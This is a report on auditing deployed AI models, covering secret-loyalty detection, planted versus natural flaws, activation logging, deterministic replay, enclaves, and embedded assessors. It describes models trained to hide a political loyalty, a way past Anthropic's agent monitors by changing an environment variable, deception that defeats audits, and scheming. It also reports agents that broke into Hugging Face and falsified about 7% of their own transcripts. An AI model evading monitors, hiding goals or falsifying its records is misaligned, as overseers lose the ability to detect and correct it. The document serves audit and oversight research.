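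### Training data as evidence

Lamerton and Roger trained models to secretly serve one politician's interests. When a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, and otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. They gave this encouragement in about 70% of test conversations with these users. With a different politician, they did so in at most 1%.

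The auditors used five techniques with fixed prompts, including direct questions, prefilling and generation without the chat format. Lamerton and Roger gave them increasing amounts of information. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never detected it, even when they were also told what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once they knew which politician benefited, the best technique detected the loyalty in five of 30 attempts (17%). An auditor could try one politician after another, but the many combinations of politician and trigger would soon make the search very large.

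Even an auditor who correctly guessed the politician and the trigger could find the loyalty hard to confirm. When both were known, automated conversations produced the loyal behaviour in the three main trained models in 40% to 50% of cases. The smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of cases before it had any loyalty training, so an auditor would need to compare several models before concluding that one had been trained to be loyal.

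Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was, from one to five. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven top-rated conversations came from the harmful set. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three. On average, samples of 100 would have contained about 12, six and three harmful conversations, so somewhat under half of them received the top rating. An investigator reading the flagged conversations needs only one clear example to start asking questions.

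These counts are small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more skilful attacker could write training data that looks innocent. The experiment does show that a few minutes with the data can reveal what extensive questioning misses, but it can't show whether training data is better evidence than the weights, because they tested no white-box methods. For an open-weight model, access to the training data depends on what the developer publishes. An insurer that trains such a model further on its past claims can at least check the data it adds, and if a vendor does the training, the insurer could require it by contract to hand that data over.

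### Models with few inputs

Queries work far better on a system with a limited set of inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used data from a trial of stroke patients to train eight models that predict death or disability from 25 facts about a patient. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

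GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times with a tool that returned only predictions, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The auditor could invent any patient and change one fact at a time, so it could test for each kind of flaw directly, and the prompt listed the three kinds to look for. A program that Liu and Yang wrote specifically for this task found all 24 flaws.

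The auditor reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% of those failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. A hospital that acted on every report would waste a lot of effort, though it could test each one with further queries before asking anyone to look at it.

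Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two models and measured how well its written formula for each model reproduced the model's predictions. The weights made almost no difference. The average $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without. But neither model had a planted flaw, so the comparison did not test whether weights help an auditor find faults. Both models were also small networks with 25 inputs, so the result is weak evidence about a language model that accepts any text.

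In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to a language model deciding insurance claims. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies explained their decisions correctly, some gave no explanation and some confidently cited facts that had not affected the decision. An insurer's model would be like the last group if it rejected a claim because of the postcode but gave a gradual leak as the reason.

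An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others, sometimes with the help of one white-box tool. Let $A_0$ be the best accuracy possible from the ten decisions and any explanation, and $A_1$ the best possible when the auditor also has the tool's output. Zhong and colleagues prove that

$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I}$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision on a new case. If the explanation already gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no white-box tool can help.

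In the experiment, when models could explain their decisions correctly, asking them for their reasons worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or misleading, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and a circuit-tracing method did not reliably help. Gradients mostly measured which facts affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts the model was reading, including ones that made no difference to the result.

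White-box access therefore helped most where an auditor could least trust what the model wrote, although the gain was modest. An automated search for better methods ran 78 experiments and improved only slightly on gradients. These models had only two billion parameters and simple rules, and Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle in such easy conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

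### Planted and unplanned faults

Every fault in these experiments was in the model's learned behaviour. An insurer with a faulty router or a corrupted cache would learn nothing about the fault from a high score on AuditBench. Eight of the nine operators' faults described earlier were of that kind. The experiments are more relevant to a fault like the flattery in GPT-4o, which came from training.

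Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to see in activations. Researchers normally plant them by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, which tends to leave a concentrated trace. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters, using 61 models of about one billion parameters. The planted behaviours were harmless, such as a preference for Italian food or false beliefs about baking cakes. Within each family, they trained the behaviour in by different methods and tuned the models to show it about equally often.

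White-box tools varied greatly in how well they detected the same behaviour, depending on the training method used to plant it. The behaviour was often harder to detect when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training, which is closer to how unplanned flaws arise, and usually much harder still when the model had learned it by copying another model's answers. No method consistently made detection easiest across behaviours and tools. A white-box tool's score on one set of planted faults is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, let alone on unplanned flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

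Other differences make planted faults harder to find. Researchers often train a model to hide its behaviour, while anyone who asks the right question can find many real flaws. In AuditBench, ordinary chat reliably uncovered the models that flattered every user. OpenAI missed flattery in GPT-4o partly because it had no launch test for it, so a broad set of conversations might have helped more than any white-box tool. A capable model might, however, work against its auditors, and *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports that deception can succeed against both black-box and white-box methods.

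Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer some of the little direct evidence on unplanned behaviour. Their method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but changes only a small random share of the parameters available for training. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should pick it up from this limited training, while other models should need more. The score is

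$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

where $e_p$ measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training on a share $p$ of the parameters, and $e_1$ how strongly it shows it after training on all of them.

They first tried this on five models with planted behaviours and five copies without them. Limited training distinguished the two groups, but ten kinds of prompting attack did not. They then tested Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that the model isn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The method also distinguished Google's Gemma 3 27B, which can express distress after several turns of conversation, from two models that don't.

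This is encouraging because nobody had planted either behaviour. But other researchers had already discovered both, finding the false claims about code through a large search for revealing prompts. Kane and colleagues therefore knew what to look for, which a general auditor would not. They also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The method is better suited to testing a particular suspicion. An insurer worried that its assistant invents policy exclusions could write examples of invented exclusions, train the assistant on them and compare the result with that of a model it trusts. It would need either the assistant's weights or access to a host's training service. Kane and colleagues think existing training services could be adapted for such audits.

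## Engineering tests of recording, replaying and verifying a model

White-box tools require a model that the auditor can run and activations that someone has saved or can recompute. An organisation with operator control can provide both, but it first needs expensive hardware for the largest models.

### Memory for the weights

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. At one byte each, 1.05 trillion parameters need about 1.05 terabytes (TB). A server with eight accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, has 1.128 TB if each chip has 141 gigabytes (GB). The weights fit on that server and leave 78 GB for the cached context of every request in progress. At two bytes each, the weights need 2.1 TB, so the operator has to buy a second server. An operator that rounds the weights to avoid buying one should audit the rounded copy,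 because that copy will make the decisions.

Serving many customers quickly takes far more hardware than holding the weights. In a post for vLLM, DaoCloud reports running GLM-5.2 in a four-bit format. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives the size of an earlier release, GLM-5.1, as about 744 billion parameters. If GLM-5.2 is about the same size, its four-bit weights take up roughly 370 GB and would fit on three 141 GB accelerators. DaoCloud used 24 newer accelerators because it wanted answers to start within 2.5 seconds on average and then take no more than 20 milliseconds per token. An auditor who reruns one claim at a time can wait longer and needs much less hardware.

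Training takes more memory than either. The auditors at the UK AI Security Institute who looked for sandbagging learned more from training the models than from reading activations. But training every weight the usual way takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or nearly 17 TB for this model. Methods that train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged need much less, so most auditors would probably use one of those.

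### Recording every activation

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next one a list of numbers called an activation vector. Suppose the model has 61 layers and each vector has 7,168 numbers of two bytes. Saving one vector per layer then takes

$$61 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 = 874{,}496 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 0.87 megabytes (MB) for a single token. Four bytes are enough to record which token it was.

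The table applies this to the insurer's 200,000 claims a year, assuming 5,000 tokens per claim. For scale, it also applies it to 45 billion tokens a day, a volume that the American telephone company AT&T has reported. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

| What the operator keeps | Per token | Per claim | Insurer, per year | 45 billion tokens, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, as token numbers | 4 bytes | 20 KB | 4 GB | 180 GB |
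| Activations from the last layer | 14 KB | 72 MB | 14 TB | 645 TB |
| One vector from every layer | 0.87 MB | 4.4 GB | 875 TB | 39 PB |

Even the bottom row leaves out the many intermediate numbers each layer computes to produce its vector. Recording smaller models also takes a lot of storage. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B would produce 6.7 TB of activations from the last layer alone.

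An operator that can't keep 39 PB a day could record a sample. Recording one request in 10,000 would produce about 4 TB a day, which might be enough to show that the model as a whole is changing, but the sample would almost certainly not include the householder's rejected claim. The operator could also save a summary of each request, such as the score from a probe for the postcode, but these summaries would help only with questions that somebody thought of beforehand.

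To investigate a particular decision, the auditor usually has to recompute the activations. At one byte per parameter, a complete copy of the weights takes up only as much disk space as the activations from about 240 claims. An insurer that wants to examine how its model made old decisions would therefore do better to keep every version of the model, with the transcripts, than to save activations.

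### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires much less than a record of activations. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. Article 12 describes these logs as records of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. At 45 billion tokens a day, six months of text would take up about 33 TB, and the activations would take up about 7,200 PB.

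These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have begun that August. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not household claims, so these duties may never apply to the insurer's water-damage cases.

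The phrase about control matters when choosing between running a model and buying access to one. A customer that uses a hosted model controls little beyond the text and labels it has saved. An organisation that runs its own serving stack also controls the logs of the router, the filters and the machines, so it may have more to keep. Either way, the legal minimum would not be enough for an insurer whose customers can complain years later.

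### Why identical requests get different answers

Recomputing a request gives the original activations only if the machine repeats the original arithmetic, or comes close to it. This is difficult because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the machine adds the numbers, and the batch size affects that order.

A language model computes very long sums, which an accelerator divides among many small processors called cores. When a batch contains many requests, each core can compute whole sums. When the batch is small, there are too few sums to keep every core busy, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds up the results. Splitting a sum can change its result because of rounding. Suppose the machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. A single core rounds away each 4 in turn and gets 1,000. If a second core adds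 the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against another cause that engineers have often blamed, cores finishing in an unpredictable order. A server would also repeat its answers if it received exactly the same requests at the same times, but a customer can't arrange this because other customers' requests are in the batch.

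Even at temperature zero, when sampling adds no randomness, a small difference like this can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

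They then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the accelerator, with batch-invariant ones, which add a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

An insurer may not mind if a model's wording changes, as long as its decision stays the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of load. With ordinary serving, the text changed between load levels on 790 problems for a Qwen3 model and 484 for Llama 3.1 70B. The final answer changed on 33 problems (2.5%) and 16 problems (1.2%) respectively. Overall accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points for each model, so an auditor who checked accuracy alone would hardly have noticed. The rate for insurance claims could be higher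 or lower, but a near-tie between two answers is likely when a claim is on the border between a sudden leak and a gradual one.

### The cost of exact replay

In its first speed test, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with ordinary serving and 42 seconds with its improved deterministic version. Other engineers soon built the idea into the two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that also makes random sampling repeatable. This mode generates the random numbers from a seed by a fixed formula, so the same request with the same seed gets the same answer at any temperature. In tests that mixed prompts of different lengths, ordinary serving produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, and the deterministic mode produced one.

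The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the load. Times below are multiples of the ordinary serving time in the same test.

| Deterministic system | Test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | Qwen3 8B, one accelerator | 1.6 |
| SGLang's mode, 2025 | Qwen3 8B, one accelerator | 1.34 on average |
| SGLang's mode, 2026 | Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.1 70B, four accelerators | 1.59 to 6.34 |
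| vLLM's mode, 2026 | The same | 2.83 to 10.3 |
| Detent, 2026 | The same | 1.01 to 1.22 |

The 2026 rows come from Xin and colleagues, who built Detent and so had an incentive to make the alternatives look bad. Some of their highest figures come from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them, so the queue kept growing. When the researchers kept each system within its own capacity, the older modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report. The summary of *CoRun* (2026), a rival system, similarly reports that batch-invariant kernels more than doubled response times and cut throughput by up to 74%.

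The older modes are slow because they use one conservative kernel for each operation, whatever the size of the batch. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving program chooses between them based on the batch, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Detent finds the few values that this choice depends on and fixes them before the service starts. It was as accurate as SGLang's mode on the maths problems. But the best values depend on the traffic. One test with long documents took more than four times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for that test. *CoRun* keeps the ordinary kernels and pads each batch to a constant size while the model writes its answers.

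A "deterministic" mode does not guarantee exact replay. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing next-token scores bit for bit. One test compares the scores a model computes while writing an answer with those it computes when reading the finished text in one pass, which is how an auditor recomputes activations.

For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched on all 384 comparisons. SGLang's matched on all 384 with one version of the attention code, but on only three with another. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, none of the four deterministic set-ups matched on every comparison. The best matched on 192 of 384, and the others on five, five and three. Both modes passed a different set of tests by Xin and colleagues on the two larger models in the table. Because results vary with the model and software, an operator has to test the combination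 it uses.

Tiny mismatches between the original and recomputed activations rarely matter to an auditor who only wants to read them. If a probe can detect the postcode in the activations from March, it should also detect it in those recomputed in June. Exact agreement is more useful when people dispute where an answer came from. On a deterministic system, an answer that differs on replay is evidence that the record is wrong or that the served system has changed.

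Qin and colleagues also built their own serving program, whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A machine-checked proof shows that the program's scheduling and cache management cannot affect a request's scores. The proof assumes the compiler is correct, but a compiler bug made Claude drop its most probable token in August 2025. The program generated answers faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and ordinary serving.

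For an exact replay, the insurer would have to record the tokens it sent, the seed, the sampling settings, the version of the weights and software, the type and number of accelerators, and any kernel settings. Xin and colleagues promise bit-identical results only within a single deployment where these details stay the same. If the insurer runs everything at eight bits to fit the model on one server, it also has to check how the activations are scaled. Some eight-bit methods use a single scale for a whole batch, so a large activation from one customer's request can change the rounding in another's.

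### Attestation

A customer without the weights can't replay the model's runs, but the host can still give the customer evidence of what ran. One way is to run the model in a secure enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. Without such protection, a cloud company can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines, as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out.

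The host loads its serving program into the enclave. At launch, the hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the program, and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a version the customer or an auditor has inspected. The customer sends its request only if the two measurements match. *Auditor in a box*, an essay on tools for outside auditors, explains that any change to the program would change the measurement.

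The connection to the enclave also needs protection. In the prototype from Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the customer's machine creates a new key for each session and agrees on a shared secret with the enclave, so nobody in between can read the messages. The weights are usually in a separate file from the program, so the measured program also has to check their fingerprint as it loads them. Otherwise a host could run an approved program with an unapproved model.

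Estimates of how much enclaves slow a model range from almost nothing to a doubling of response time. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the slowdown on two generations of Nvidia chips. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting. The delay between tokens grew by about 1% with serving software that Nvidia had adapted for enclaves. With vLLM, which had not been adapted, it grew by about 30% on a busy server and by more than 100% on a lightly loaded one. Most of their figures come from a single run per condition.

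The accelerator does arithmetic at full speed inside an enclave. The delay comes from its exchanges with the main processor, because every command and piece of data has to pass through an encrypted staging area. A busy server does more arithmetic per exchange, so the delay is proportionally smaller. Techniques that normally save time can also add delay in an enclave. Phala, another vendor, found that vLLM's practice of preparing one step while finishing the last normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step but adds about 4 in an enclave. NVIDIA reports "minimal performance overheads" for a Qwen model on SGLang. That agrees with Verma and Drean's results for adapted software, but it wouldn't be a safe guide for an insurer that uses vLLM.

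Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is sound. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) warns that attestation alone can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors, either in the enclave or in the software it runs. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review by the security company Trail of Bits of the enclaves Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI. The review found 28 issues that a customer would not have discovered by checking only the signature, including eight that might have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees.

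Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a deployed example, handles requests that need a larger model than an Apple device can run. Apple publishes each production version of the server software in a public log, and a device sends its request only to a server that can prove it is running a logged version. Outside researchers can inspect that software. *OpenPcc* (2026) says Google's comparable service is harder to check because its code is closed and Google provides no program file to examine. The paper adds that Anthropic has published an overview of an enclave design but no system that others could deploy.

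Apple designed its service for privacy, which limits its value as a template for audits. The servers discard each request after answering it and keep no general-purpose log. A user can check which software handled a request, but nobody can replay the request later because Apple keeps no record of it. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference also lists restricted operator access among the guarantees of such a system. An insurer that wanted both privacy and an audit trail would need the measured program itself to save each transcript, perhaps encrypted with the insurer's own key.

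### Activation fingerprints

A host can also save a small trace of the model's activations for someone else to check later. Every 32 tokens, Ong and colleagues' TOPLOC selects the 128 largest values in the last layer's vector, along with their positions. The largest values are the least affected by rounding. When the researchers computed the same vectors in two ways for 2,000 requests, the floating-point exponents matched for 99.5% of the top 128 values but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

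TOPLOC finds a polynomial that passes through 128 points, each a value and its position, and stores the coefficients as a fingerprint. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 768 for storing the values and positions separately. At 45 billion tokens a day, the fingerprints would take about 360 GB a day, compared with 39 PB for storing a vector from every layer.

The checker needs the weights and the transcript. It runs the model over the finished text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it one token at a time. It then compares the large values with those in the fingerprint. The check allows for different hardware by accepting up to 38 mismatched powers of two out of 128, as long as the remaining differences are small. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Ong and colleagues report that the method takes the host 0.26 milliseconds per token and that a check takes 81 milliseconds.

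In the researchers' experiments, genuine answers passed on every combination of chips and attention code, and answers generated by a different model or under a hidden system prompt always failed. Even a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches. The perfect score is probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers set the limits after studying the errors in some of the same tests.

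A dishonest host could still evade the method by having a model that is cheaper to run write the answer, then running the advertised model over that text to produce the fingerprint. The fingerprint would be valid because the advertised model did process the text. Checking how improbable the text is under the advertised model might catch some of these cases. Ong and colleagues also say that small prompt edits and slight further training are much harder to detect, and that 8-bit and 16-bit copies differ only narrowly.

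An insurer that runs its own model could save fingerprints of the activations behind its decisions. If it had done so for the water-damage claim in March, a match in June would be good evidence that the recomputed activations are close to the original ones. A mismatch might reveal a temporary fault that would not recur on replay, such as the corrupted cache in Zhipu's servers. The fingerprint is too small to reconstruct the activations from, so the insurer would still need the weights to recompute them.

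### Zero-knowledge proofs

Checking a fingerprint requires the weights, so a customer of a closed model cannot use this method unless a trusted third party does the checking. Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. The host publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the host to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it produces a mathematical proof that running those weights on the request gives that answer.

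Generating these proofs takes too much computing to be practical for a large language model in daily use. Ong and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to generate a proof for one computation with a 13-billion-parameter model. They estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days at that rate. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, so a host that proved one pass over the finished text could probably be much faster. Still, MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes the slowdown as several orders of magnitude, and enclaves look far more practical for now.

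Most such systems also require the host to rewrite the model as a circuit of simple arithmetic steps. Ong and colleagues say that this reduces the model's quality and prevents the host from using fast serving software. The customer would then have proof about a slightly different model from the one the developer tested. The proof also covers only the computation in the circuit, so the customer learns nothing from it about a router or filter that the host left out.

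### Reading activations inside an enclave

Enclaves can also give an outside auditor some white-box access without handing over the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, agree with Casper and colleagues that outside evaluators need to see models' internals. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but think this isn't feasible at present, so they look for secure ways to evaluate models remotely.

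Pour Demain, a policy institute in Brussels where Farrell works, has since tried out such an arrangement. The developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the tests, and both agree on the program that runs the tests. The weights stay inside the enclave, which releases only the agreed results. Pour Demain's design lets the auditor capture activations, alter them and compute gradients. Its trial used vllm-lens, a UK AI Security Institute tool that copies out a model's activations as the model runs. The model was GLM-5.1, on eight H200 accelerators. Each accelerator has 141 GB of memory, so the weights must have been stored at about one byte per parameter or less.

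McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33% to 38% in their description of the trial on the website of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves. Their breakdown lists 33.4% for GLM-5.1. The 38% figure comes from a set of runs whose times they also publish.

| Set-up | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM, issuing commands one at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
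| The same, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The tool itself adds very little delay. vLLM normally saves time by recording the hundreds of commands needed for each token and replaying them with a single command. The code that copies activations doesn't run during a replay, so vllm-lens turns the recording off and the main processor issues every command separately. Each command has to cross the encrypted link, the part of the machine that an enclave slows down.

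The published overhead compares the enclave with the same slow set-up outside it. An operator deciding whether to record activations would want a comparison with ordinary serving, which shows a much larger overhead. Time rises almost fivefold, from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds, and most of that increase occurs even without the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording on for every layer that the auditor isn't reading, but nobody had built this when they wrote.

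The trial measured speed, so it doesn't show whether an auditor working this way would find more faults. A fivefold slowdown would be hard to accept in a service with customers waiting, but it would hardly matter to an auditor who reruns a few hundred disputed claims overnight.

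## Reports from outside assessors admitted to developers' systems

An enclave lets an auditor test a developer's model remotely, but a developer can also bring the auditor inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, calls this an embedded assessment. The assessors' access to internal systems, staff and unpublished information is comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, but the developer keeps all operator control.

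### The case for going inside

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested a model through an interface, often shortly before its release. Evaluators learn little from such tests about how the developer uses the model internally. Developers let their models write code, run experiments and monitor other models, sometimes with access to sensitive systems, and the risk from this use depends on permissions and monitoring that customers never encounter.

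In March 2026 a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the monitors for Anthropic's internal agents (models that carry out tasks with tools, largely on their own). Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single environment variable made an agent's traffic appear to come from elsewhere, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. The monitors also missed every call that one agent made to a helper agent. Neither flaw was in the weights, and METR described the first as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

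Working on site also has a security advantage. A remote assessor needs credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy the weights or insert a backdoor. An assessor on the developer's premises can use the company's devices in a locked room, as European Central Bank inspectors do when they visit a bank.

Apollo Research evaluates models for scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers don't want and conceals them. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and disappear before the end. A scheming model can escape detection after training only if it avoids obvious misbehaviour whenever its developers have effective oversight and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict how it would act in other situations.

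Developers could unintentionally remove warning signs from a model's reasoning. If engineers notice alarming reasoning in a half-trained model, they might sensibly add training examples with more pleasant reasoning. But if they do this often enough, they end up selecting a model whose reasoning looks harmless, whether or not its behaviour is. The finished weights contain no record of these repairs. In a related accident at Anthropic, according to Charnock and colleagues, a configuration error made the reward depend partly on the model's scratchpad reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could make that reasoning a less reliable sign of harmful behaviour.

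Apollo proposes to expand access in stages. Assessors would begin by testing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. These tests can show that a model has some tendency, but not whether training was rewarding it. To find that out, assessors need the training data and the rewards the model received. Even the complete data would not show why engineers added a particular dataset, so assessors would also review a record of the problems the developer saw and how it responded. Assessors could do all of this during training, whereas testing the finished model delays its release.

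Apollo Research acknowledges that the argument is speculative. Nobody there has seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo also hopes to do this work itself. But tests before release can miss more ordinary failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff began to use it. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

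METR also wants outsiders to investigate when something goes wrong, with the ability to run the models involved and search the training data for the cause. It has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### The Hugging Face investigation

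In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI then admitted three outside investigators. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Their investigation is a good test of how far a few people with inside access can audit a very large record.

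The record covered about 1,200 agents that communicated through a shared message board. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports traffic of more than 70,000 messages and files, while Charnock and colleagues report 1.2 million board entries. Neither source explains the difference. The investigators also reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of what agents wrote and did.

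The three assessors had planned to spend two days on site, but even in six days they could not have read everything. If each had read one board entry every ten seconds for eight hours a day, they would have finished about 52,000 of the 1.2 million entries, or 4%, and no transcripts. So they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in API credits.

The AI readers were unreliable. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the AI readers used models similar to those in the incident, and that the reasoning in the transcripts often swayed them. Wijk told the paper that the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous". This bias is worse than random error, which would partly cancel out over 1,300 transcripts. A reader that tends to accept an agent's account of itself will keep making the same kind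 of mistake, and adding more readers of the same kind won't help.

Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, point out that the tools evaluators use to inspect such records also need to be evaluated. Investigators could borrow the method of the planted-fault experiments by adding transcripts with known misconduct to the records and counting how many the AI readers flag. They could then use the result to estimate how much misconduct the readers have missed elsewhere.

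The investigators also estimated that the transcripts lacked about 10% of the agents' activity, because some workspaces had reset and some runs had ended early. Agents had falsified the commands and outputs recorded in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, or roughly 90 of them. An organisation that runs its own model with tools could face the same problem, even with complete operator control. It would need to log commands somewhere the model can't write to.

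OpenAI also restricted the investigation. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The Indian Express says that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the scope to the week of the attack, although Wijk and colleagues give the scope as 26 June to 13 July. The whole incident lasted about two months, and for most of that time the public has only OpenAI's own report, which goes into less depth.

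Despite these limits, the newspaper called the investigators' 91-page report the most comprehensive account of the incident so far. Being at the company let them ask staff how OpenAI had put its datasets together and request a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved inadequate. This access gave them better evidence and a better idea of what was missing, but it did little to speed up the reading.

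### The promises and the November agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

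On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies and tests AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. The table lists terms from the announcements, as quoted or reported by the newsletter thezvi, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash means these sources give no specific term.

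| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitor and debug training runs | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Models in training | Relevant checkpoints from that run | Selected public and unreleased models |
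| Activations | – | Yes | – | – |
| Data and records | Code, training data, reasoning and rewards from training, flagged behaviour, record of interventions | – | Transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Alignment tests and results, safety documents |
| Staff | Approved employees; Apollo can suggest others | – | – | Researchers who can give context |
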